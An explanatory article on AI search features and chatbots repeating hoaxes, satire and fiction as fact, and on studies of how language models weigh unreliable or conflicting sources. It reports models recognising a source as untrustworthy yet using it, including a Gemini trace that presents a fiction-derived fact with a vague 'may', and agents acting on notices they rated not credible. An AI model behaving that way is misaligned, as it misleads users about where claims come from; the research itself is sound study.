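The third case was a deliberate test. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. She told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted the material to look credible to an AI system and to a person who did not read closely. She therefore gave it the form of medical research and filled it with giveaways:

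- The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that translates roughly as "lying loser".
- His university did not exist, and neither did the city it was in.
- The title of one paper promised "An RCT with an r-BS design". (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)
- The text stated "This entire paper is made up" and described the 50 participants as made-up individuals.
- The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and Professor Ross Geller, a character from *Friends*.
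- The funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, the Galactic Triad and Lord of the Rings.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about bixonimania by name, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

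Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A cautious reader might treat a rare disease with thin evidence in roughly the same way, but ruling out other conditions is no reason to suggest one that a paper describes as made up.

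But the chatbots may not have seen that sentence. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, the first preprint on 26 April and the second, with "r-BS" in its title, on 6 May. Answers given before 26 April cannot have come from either paper. Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text from the web enters a model's training data, but companies rarely train and release a new model within a few weeks. The earliest answers more likely came from live web searches that found the blog posts.

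The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around their eyes. Their discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. The reference list includes Izgubljenovic's name and the "r-BS design", which could have made anyone who checked it suspicious, but a search system that retrieved only the sentence about bixonimania would have found no sign of the hoax.

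Banchhor and colleagues presumably believed what they wrote, so a chatbot that read their article could have correctly judged it sincere and still been misled about the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models treat bixonimania as more credible, which is plausible, but she does not compare their answers from before and after it appeared.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026. According to the notice, which is listed under the article's authors (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*), the reason was three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server has removed both papers. After *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers. By then the task was much easier, because a web search for the disease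 would have found news reports that it was fake.

### Horror fiction written as case files

The SCP (Special Containment Procedures) Foundation is a collaborative fiction website whose contributors write reports about supernatural objects and creatures. The reports imitate the secret files of an organisation that captures such things. The site has a prominent disclaimer that its entries are fiction, and the writers are not mocking anyone or trying to fool their readers. But part of the fun is that an individual entry looks like an official record.

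In June 2026 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, reported at least 20 cases in which AI Overviews presented SCP horror fiction as fact. One entry was SCP-565, or "Ed's Head", a human head that walks across the seabed on strands of its own brain. According to the AI Overview, which didn't mention fiction, dental and DNA records linked the head to a dead man named Edward Belltram. It also directed readers to the "official" document. A few other answers referred to an entry's "lore" or to the SCP "universe", which would help only readers who already knew that those words implied fiction.

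SCP-426 is a fictional toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster. The AI Overview about it began, "Hello, I am SCP-426". The model may have been continuing the joke or copying the page's style, and it could have done either without treating the toaster as real.

The other answers are open to a similar reading. An SCP number usually refers only to something in the stories, and Harrison Dupré accepts that most people who search for one are probably fans. A fan may want a plot summary, and summaries of novels do not usually repeat that the characters are invented. She objects that some searchers will be children who saw a frightening story on social media and want to know whether it is true. The AI Overview for SCP-565 fails those children whether or not the model could identify the text as fiction, and a few words labelling it as fiction would not have spoiled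 the summary for anyone else.

Google did not immediately reply to her questions. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) reports that a later search did not reproduce the SCP-565 answer, and that AI Mode, Google's separate chat-like search tool, labelled the entry fictional.

### Three possible causes

The model may have misjudged the author's intent. The search system or an earlier copy of the text may have removed the evidence needed to judge it. Or the system may have had only one relevant page for the question. More than one of these can be true of the same answer, and outsiders can see little besides the answers, the linked pages and what Google has chosen to explain. They don't know which passages the search system passed to the model, or whether the model would have called those passages a joke if asked.

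The answer about eating rocks is the strongest case for misjudgement. ResFrac's copy kept so many absurd details that a competent reader could have recognised the satire without seeing The Onion's name. If the model received the whole passage, it either failed to recognise the satire or recognised it and used the claim anyway. It had far fewer clues if it received only the opening sentence.

There is also evidence that something went wrong before the model wrote anything. The Journal (2024) reproduces a post by the journalist Tom Warren, who noticed that the advice about rocks also appeared in Google's featured snippets, an older feature that displays an extract from a web page without needing a language model to compose an answer. Google's systems had therefore selected the joke as a useful response without AI Overviews. One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) adds that the ordinary result identified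 its source more clearly, which gave the user a better chance of catching the mistake.

In the SCP case, the evidence suggests that the problem lay more in how the system used information than in how it judged the source. AI Mode identified the same entry as fiction, so at least one of Google's search tools had the necessary information. But the two tools may use different models, prompts and pages, and the AI Overview may have changed between the tests, so one correct answer from AI Mode cannot show how the model behind the AI Overview interpreted the text.

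Loss of context best explains the Cwmbran answer. The claim was plausible, the clues to Black's intent were all outside it, and the article displayed below the AI Overview was a copy by someone who apparently believed the story. No reader could have worked out Black's intent from that copy alone. But copying may not have caused the error, because the system may also have retrieved Black's own page and ignored his notice. For the glue answer, the username was available on Reddit, but it is unknown whether the search system passed it to the model.

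Google attributes the rocks answer to a data void. It says that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few websites discussed the question seriously. That is believable, but the void was not complete, because the answer also included a warning about pebbles in the large intestine, which must have come from another page or from the model's training. A data void is a poor explanation for the glue answer, because many people have written sincerely about how to make pizza.

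At first, anyone who searched for bixonimania by name could find only pages written by Osmanovic Thunström's team, which had invented the word. Other sources covered the symptoms, and when asked about those, the chatbots found better explanations first.

A void does not excuse a bad answer, because the lack of other sources can itself be evidence. Suppose that an odd claim has a prior probability of 0.20 of being a joke, or odds of 1:4. If Berkeley geologists really had told Americans to eat rocks, many newspapers would have covered it, so the chance of finding the claim on only one website might be 1%. For a joke, the chance might be 50%. Finding only one website then multiplies the odds by 50, to 12.5:1, and raises the probability of a joke to about 0.93. For a local record about roundabouts, the two chances might be 40% and 50%. The probability would rise only to 0.24, because true but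 minor local news often appears on a single site. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Someone with access to the search system could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. They could ask the model whether the retrieved text was meant seriously, then restore the masthead, date and any notice, then add several sincere pages on the same subject. If restoring the masthead fixed the answer, missing context was at least part of the problem. If the model correctly called the text a joke but still repeated its claim, better detection of satire would not help. Researchers have run similar controlled tests with unreliable documents, but nobody has published one for the four incidents.

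### How often such answers occur

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides the best public measure of how accurately AI Overviews report their sources. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 65% of the time. A language model split the answers into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

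The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the pages contradicted each other. People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The 11.0% figure is probably too high. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages, including those on Reddit and YouTube, so claims drawn from them could look unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly flagged, because the pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

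More importantly, the audit measures whether answers match the pages they cite, not whether they are true. The claim that Berkeley geologists recommend eating a small rock a day matches ResFrac's page almost word for word, so it would count as clearly supported. So would the claim about Cwmbran if the AI Overview cited LearnDrive. The glue tip would probably have counted as unsupported, but only because the researchers could not read the Reddit post behind it. An answer would also get no credit for warning that its source was satirical, because the rules for extracting claims exclude statements about the source.

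Citing more credible websites would not necessarily increase the share of supported claims. In the audit, Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (about 0.045). By 2026, AI Overviews relied on social media and forums much less than the ordinary results did, with 14% of their links going to such sites compared with 41% on the first page of results. Reddit accounted for under 1% of the links in AI Overviews. This is consistent with Google's promise to limit user-generated content, but there is no comparable measurement from before the promise.

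Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews are actually* describes an analysis reported by The New York Times in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly. One wrong answer gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google objected that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

Neither study was designed to count repeated jokes, and an audit of this size could easily miss them. If one AI Overview in 10,000 repeated a joke as fact, there would be a 47% chance that a sample of 7,583 contained none. At the same rate, if two billion people each saw one AI Overview a day, 200,000 of those answers would repeat a joke as fact. Trending searches are also the wrong place to look for data voids. Just over half of those in the audit were about sport, which people write about constantly.

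The famous incidents are not a representative sample of errors, because people shared them for being funny. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) reports hearing that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. People are unlikely to share a museum date that is wrong by one year. Gruber points out that everyone laughed at the pizza answer's advice about glue, even though its advice to mix the cheese into the sauce was just as wrong.

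Incident reports also leave out the total number of answers, so they can't show how common these mistakes are. A thousand screenshots of absurd answers could come from a billion answers, at a rate of one in a million, or from a million answers, at a rate of one in a thousand. Some screenshots may be fake, and some real ones came from people trying to provoke a mistake. Harrison Dupré's 20 SCP cases are better documented than most, but she does not report how many entries she searched for, so no failure rate can be calculated from them, even for SCP.

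People tend to fill in the missing figure for how often this happens with numbers that measure something else. A viral thread in 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral explains that this was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day. Google reported in 2024 that it had found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers content that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, so it would not include an answer that got a town's roundabouts wrong.

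## Models told to ignore untrustworthy documents

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) give a model a set of documents, tell it to discard the less trustworthy ones, and check whether it uses them anyway. They cite as motivation the answers in which Google's model recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Nobody outside Google could see which passages the model had read before giving those answers, whereas Ahdritz and Kleiman control every document in their test.

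### An institute with two budgets

One of the test's subjects is the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services, an invented US government agency. An article in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica gives its annual budget as $11 billion. In a short story in the style of fanfiction.net, a website for amateur fiction, a mother who needs help with her son's care recalls reading somewhere that the budget is $9.5 billion. A model that sees both documents should give the budget as $11 billion.

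The test works only if the agency is fictional, because a model that gave the right budget for NASA might have remembered it from training and ignored both documents. A model that answers $9.5 billion for the invented institute almost certainly got the figure from Clara's story. Ahdritz and Kleiman can also generate new agencies if the existing ones appear in a model's training data.

The researchers invented 600 subjects, split equally among government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters, and gave each a numerical fact, such as a budget, a number of witnesses or a death toll. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote about them in the style of seven sources, using real samples as a guide. From roughly most to least trustworthy, the sources were Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan (an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire), fanfiction.net and "Unknown". The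 "Unknown" documents were rambling conspiracy theories with no named author. Every document carried a label with its supposed source.

### Three tasks

In the single-source task, the model gets one untrustworthy document, 15 irrelevant pages taken at random from the web, and a question that only the untrustworthy document answers. It should reply "I don't know".

In the contradiction task, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, as with the institute's two budgets. The model should give the reliable document's figure. Answering "I don't know" or giving both figures counts as an error.

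In the summary task, the model writes a short factual passage based on one reliable and one unreliable document, each containing a fact the other lacks. A second language model then checks whether the unreliable document's fact appears in the summary.

The table shows the percentage of errors. For contradictions and summaries, the figures are averages over the three reliable sources (Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer questions in some tests, so its figures are less precise.

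| Task and unreliable source | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source: 4chan | 100 | 97 | 99 | 96 | 37 |
| Single source: fan fiction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 71 |
| Single source: Unknown | 99 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| Contradiction: Reddit | 29 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Contradiction: 4chan | 11 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Contradiction: fan fiction | 26 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
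| Contradiction: Unknown | 14 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Summary: Reddit | 71 | 87 | 73 | 73 | 63 |
| Summary: 4chan | 26 | 64 | 48 | 28 | 7 |
| Summary: fan fiction | 39 | 80 | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Summary: Unknown | 28 | 39 | 43 | 28 | 9 |

When given a single unreliable source, every model erred more than 35% of the time, and all except Gemini 2.5 Pro copied the source in the great majority of cases. Larger models did no better. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed at least 99% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed 100% of the time.

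The same models did far better when a reliable document was also available. OpenAI's o3 repeated the figure from fan fiction almost every time when it had nothing else, but erred only 5% of the time when it could choose an encyclopedia or newspaper instead. The source's quality therefore affected o3's answers mainly when a better document was available.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, do better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only for contradictions. On the single-source task, o3 and o4-mini did about as badly as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In summaries, o3 used facts from 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed rants more often than GPT-4o did. It also seems odd that o3's error rate on contradictions was 28% when a Wikipedia article contradicted an "Unknown" document, but under 5% when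 the reliable article imitated Britannica or the New York Times.

The order of the documents also affected accuracy, although order has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the reliable document came first, by roughly 7 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o was often more accurate when the reliable document came last, by up to 22 points. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini was mostly unaffected.

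To check that the results did not depend on GPT-4o's imitations, Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a harmless contradiction into each pair, such as different colours for a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29% and Gemini's was 24%. But Gemini's figure includes the 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know", so it could have repeated the unreliable site's detail in only about 2% of cases.

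### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked Gemini to explain its abstentions on the news articles, it often described one source as better. In one case, where two articles disagreed about whether Colin Powell wore a yellow or a pink shirt, Gemini rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still did not choose its answer. They treat this as a failure to act on its own judgement. That seems a little harsh, because the articles in a pair could be up to five days apart, and Powell may have worn different shirts on different days.

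A reasoning trace from the summary task is better evidence. Gemini had a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story about an invented agency. Early in the trace, it wrote that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source" and that it would mention the story's grant programmes only if another document confirmed them. No other document did, but Gemini still wrote in its draft that the agency might offer grants for local projects, and in the final summary that the agency "may" run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story. A reader would take "may" as ordinary caution and could not tell that the programme came from fiction.

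Ahdritz and Kleiman say that this was a common error for Gemini, which often identified an unreliable source and then stopped applying its own warning as the reasoning went on. They also say that all the models could correctly state which sources were better than others. They give examples of this but no scores, so their test shows that models can recognise a bad source and still use it, but not how often each model does so.

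### Why a model might copy a story

Some of the single-source errors may come from the instructions. Ahdritz and Kleiman say the models were told to ignore any source that was not unambiguously trustworthy, but the prompt they print is weaker. It tells the model to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy", and to answer "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. "Less trustworthy" is a comparison, and in this task the model has no other document on the subject to compare the source with.

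The 15 irrelevant pages may make copying more likely. If one document out of 16 mentions an obscure institute and the question is about that institute's budget, the task looks like finding the right page and copying the number. Ahdritz and Kleiman do not report a version without the irrelevant pages, or one with a stricter warning, so their results cannot distinguish this explanation from poor judgement of sources. They acknowledge that models sometimes suspected the facts were fictional, which could also have changed how they treated the task.

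Fiction can also contain true background facts. A novel set in London usually puts the Thames in the right place, and an amateur writer who mentions a federal agency's budget may have looked it up. A careful person with no other source might say that a short story gives the budget as $9.5 billion, but that they haven't checked it. The prompt rules out that caveat by telling the model to write only the answer. In the summary task, the model can say where a fact came from, but the scoring rule counts the unreliable document's fact as an error even if the model names its source.

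Whether a model should guess depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that gives its answer a probability p of being right should expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer costs one point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it costs nine points, the model needs to be more than 90% sure. The prompt does not state a cost, but the scoring treats abstention as correct however plausible the figure is.

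A model could get a perfect score on this test by learning which web addresses to avoid, without considering what an author meant. Clara's author is not joking, mocking anyone or trying to deceive, and the writers of the conspiratorial documents may believe every word. Some posts in the style of 4chan may be satirical, but the test does not separate them from sincere ones.

### Newer models and track records

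All the models in the SMeL Test date from early 2025 or before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, several of them much newer. In each of their invented scenarios, two sources support different answers. One source has been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. To measure recognition and use separately, the researchers ask the model in one conversation which source has the better record and in another which answer the model itself supports. They then swap the two records and measure how much the model's answers shift.

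Zhang and colleagues don't mark either answer as correct, but the better source's answer is more likely to be right if the records reflect the sources' true accuracy and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the odds for the other source's answer are (7/8 × 1/2) : (1/8 × 1/2), or 7:1, a probability of about 0.88. A model that always picked the likelier answer would change its answer every time the records were swapped, an effect of 100 percentage points.

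| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the better source almost every time, but they differed greatly in how much this affected their answers. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, showed no gap between identifying the better source and relying on it, so not every language model has this problem. However, the scenarios state each source's record outright, so a model that does well on them might still struggle to recognize fiction from a page's style and address.

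Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point with every prompt they tried, although the model could usually identify the better source.

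Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites instead of stated records. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named site had given a different figure and asked again. When two sites' figures for the same question had the same degree of error, the models moved further towards the more reliable site's figure in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether the new figure was closer to the truth, but no better at giving weight to reliable sites.

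Part of the problem was that the models did not rate the sites accurately enough. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of published reliability ratings. The amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.46 with its own rating of the site. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings, but this probably overstates the failure, because the size of a sensible change also depends on how far the new figure is from the first answer. Asking for a rating still raised the correlation between the size of the change and the site's actual reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09.

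### Noticing a flaw without discounting it

A model may also notice a problem with a document's content and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as customer retention of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

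When the models reviewed such a claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, they gave the impossible statistic about three-quarters of the extra weight they gave a valid one. The five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned this statistic in their traces only 12% to 29% of the time, and when they did, they still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided to give the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI" (confidence interval).

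The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models reviewing a single claim had been told to look for statistical problems. They also criticised every valid claim they saw. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the group chat, including a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that this made the models more sceptical in general, not better at judging, because trust in valid statistics fell too. For Claude Opus 4.5, though, the checklist reduced trust in the impossible statistics considerably more than in the valid ones. The weight of the impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28 and that of the valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following this one.

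Models that run their own searches have similar trouble. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built invented websites and put one false article at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, although it could keep searching and read any number of truthful articles. The false article was designed to look credible, so the result shows a failure to check a plausible source more than trust in an obviously bad one. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) is closer to the SMeL finding, because its research agents adopted false conclusions from planted documents that other models had consistently classified as misleading.

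### Acting on a notice that the model distrusts

The gap is more serious when a model can act as well as write. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then a user asked it to carry out what the notice said, using simulated tools. The models still carried out between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had rated 3 or lower.

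Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a payment or password, but acted on 48% of the notices about changes such as new schedules and locations, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. Its decisions seem to have depended more on whether the action was recognisably dangerous than on how credible it had rated the notice.

The user's request explains part of the result. The models acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when users asked for the action directly, but on 27% when users just forwarded the notice and asked the model to deal with it appropriately. An assistant might reasonably assume that someone who tells it to update a calendar has already checked the new date. It would then be deferring to the user rather than the notice, though it should still mention its doubts. Kanaan and colleagues did not record whether the models gave a warning when they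 acted.

The models carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points more often on average when they weren't first asked to rate credibility, so a test that asks for a rating first will make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use. A general warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% of the false notices, but the model also carried out fewer genuine requests correctly, down from 89% to 48%.

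## Conflicting documents from named sources

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document disagrees with what a model learned in training or with another document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied conflicts with memory by swapping names in passages. In one example, they changed a sentence about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". Their memorization ratio is the share of answers that match the model's memory, among those that match either its memory or the altered passage. On familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They counted the altered passage's answer as correct because they wanted models to accept updated information, whereas the SMeL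 Test rewards models for rejecting a document.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that passages made by swapping names were too clumsy to convince a model. One such passage called London the capital of the USA and mentioned its Washington Monument. The researchers instead had ChatGPT write fluent passages that contradicted a model's answer. GPT-4 kept its original answer only 9% of the time when it was given two of these passages and nothing else, but 65% of the time when it was given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it. Models generally chose the answer that more documents supported, and for some models the order of the documents mattered a lot. Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last.

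### Two records of one birthday

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name attached to a document affects which of two conflicting documents a model follows. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. Because the entities are fictional, a model can't settle the conflict from memory. In one pair, the two tables are identical except for Sarah Kim's date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other.

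The sources were also invented, so that a model could not rely on what it knew about a particular newspaper. There were four types: government agencies (the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the Arvenholm Examiner), named people (Matthew Chen) and social media users (@GrantedMortal7505). The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model chose between the two dates, labelled A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter. They showed every pair in both orders because many models strongly favoured one position.

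Their measure of source preference is the change in the probability of an answer once the prompt names the sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the date in the first table a probability of 0.60 when no sources are named, just because that table comes first. If the prompt attributes the first table to the civil registry and the second to a social media user, the probability might rise to 0.75, a preference of 0.15 for the registry. With the tables swapped, the registry's date starts at 0.40 and might rise to 0.57, a preference of 0.17. The average preference over both orders is 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

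In both orders of this invented example, naming the sources doubled the odds of the registry's date. The same doubling would raise a model's probability for that date from 0.98 to only 0.99, so the measure understates how much sources influence models with a strong position bias. Schuster and colleagues did find smaller source preferences in models with more position bias (a correlation of −0.4), and they describe their estimates as conservative.

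### Which sources the models favoured

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers and then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction, changed the answer labels or drew less attention to the sources.

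The models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. To check that the models were not just reacting to big numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Personal details had less effect, though most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. The researchers had expected a preference for men, because studies of human readers show that they tend to find men more credible.

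In an experiment with real news sites, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability on how far models changed their answers, although both effects were small.

A model's preferences among real sources can depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models equivalent content under different source names. The models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal has no special authority on computer vision.

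Other preferences are harder to defend. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for items such as products, hotels and papers on a user's behalf. The models chose an item from a favoured source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source. Supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference. A buyer who knows little about two products may reasonably rely on the seller's name, but should rely on it less after reading the specifications.

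Schuster and colleagues do not claim that their ranking is correct. They mention a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would be wrong in this case.

### Choosing when nothing settles the question

When the two tables don't name their sources, nothing in them shows which of Sarah Kim's birthdays is correct. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59%).

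When the sources were named, the probability of abstaining fell in only three models, stayed the same in two and rose in eight, mostly by very little. It fell from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5-32B but rose from 46% to 56% in Qwen2.5-14B. Naming the sources should make abstention less attractive, at least when one is a civil registry and the other an anonymous user, but the average also includes pairs such as a named person against a social media user, where the sources are little help. The instruction to reply with "the correct answer and nothing else" may also have discouraged abstention. Even so, a user who saw only the chosen date would usually have no sign that the model had almost no basis for choosing it.

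### Stated and actual preferences

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. They compared the answers with the models' choices between tables for 15 pairs of source types, such as newspapers against named people or older people against younger ones. Testing 13 models gave 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people over those from older people, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

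A model's answers about credibility therefore usually predict which source it will favour, but overstate how strongly. The reversals don't prove that a model is failing to act on its own judgement, because the questions were about credibility in general and the tables were about particular facts. Models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their actual ones, possibly because the direct question has a conventional answer that they could have learned from similar text.

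### Repeating a weak source

Xie and colleagues found that models tend to follow the majority of documents, but a claim made by most documents has more sources supporting it and also appears more often in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues separated these two factors by pairing a government table with a conflicting claim from social media, presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
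|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model favoured the social media claim over the government's when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. The models still favoured the government's claim when two users shared one table, so repeating the text affected their choices far more than adding a second source.

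Suppose the registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 80% of the time. If they give different dates and one of them must be right, the odds in favour of the registry are 19:4, a probability of 0.83. A second user who independently gives the same date as the first lowers this to 19:16, or 0.54. A second copy of the first user's table should leave it at 0.83. Real cases often fall in between, because people online copy each other. A search can return several copies of one joke, as with the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts, and a model swayed by repetition could treat them as confirmation.

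The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of the sources.

### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and adjusted a second copy, the "student". Each training example had two versions of the same conflict, one of which repeated a table. The student learned to minimise this quantity:

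loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second trains the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the original model would answer it without the repetition. A final round of training used only the first term. The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student could not succeed just by memorising how to treat particular types of source.

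The researchers combined this training with a prompt about credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. But the student's ordinary preference for the government table also fell by more than a quarter, from 29.6 points to 21.5, although the training was meant to preserve it. When the government competed with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, which may be an improvement but is also a change from the original model.

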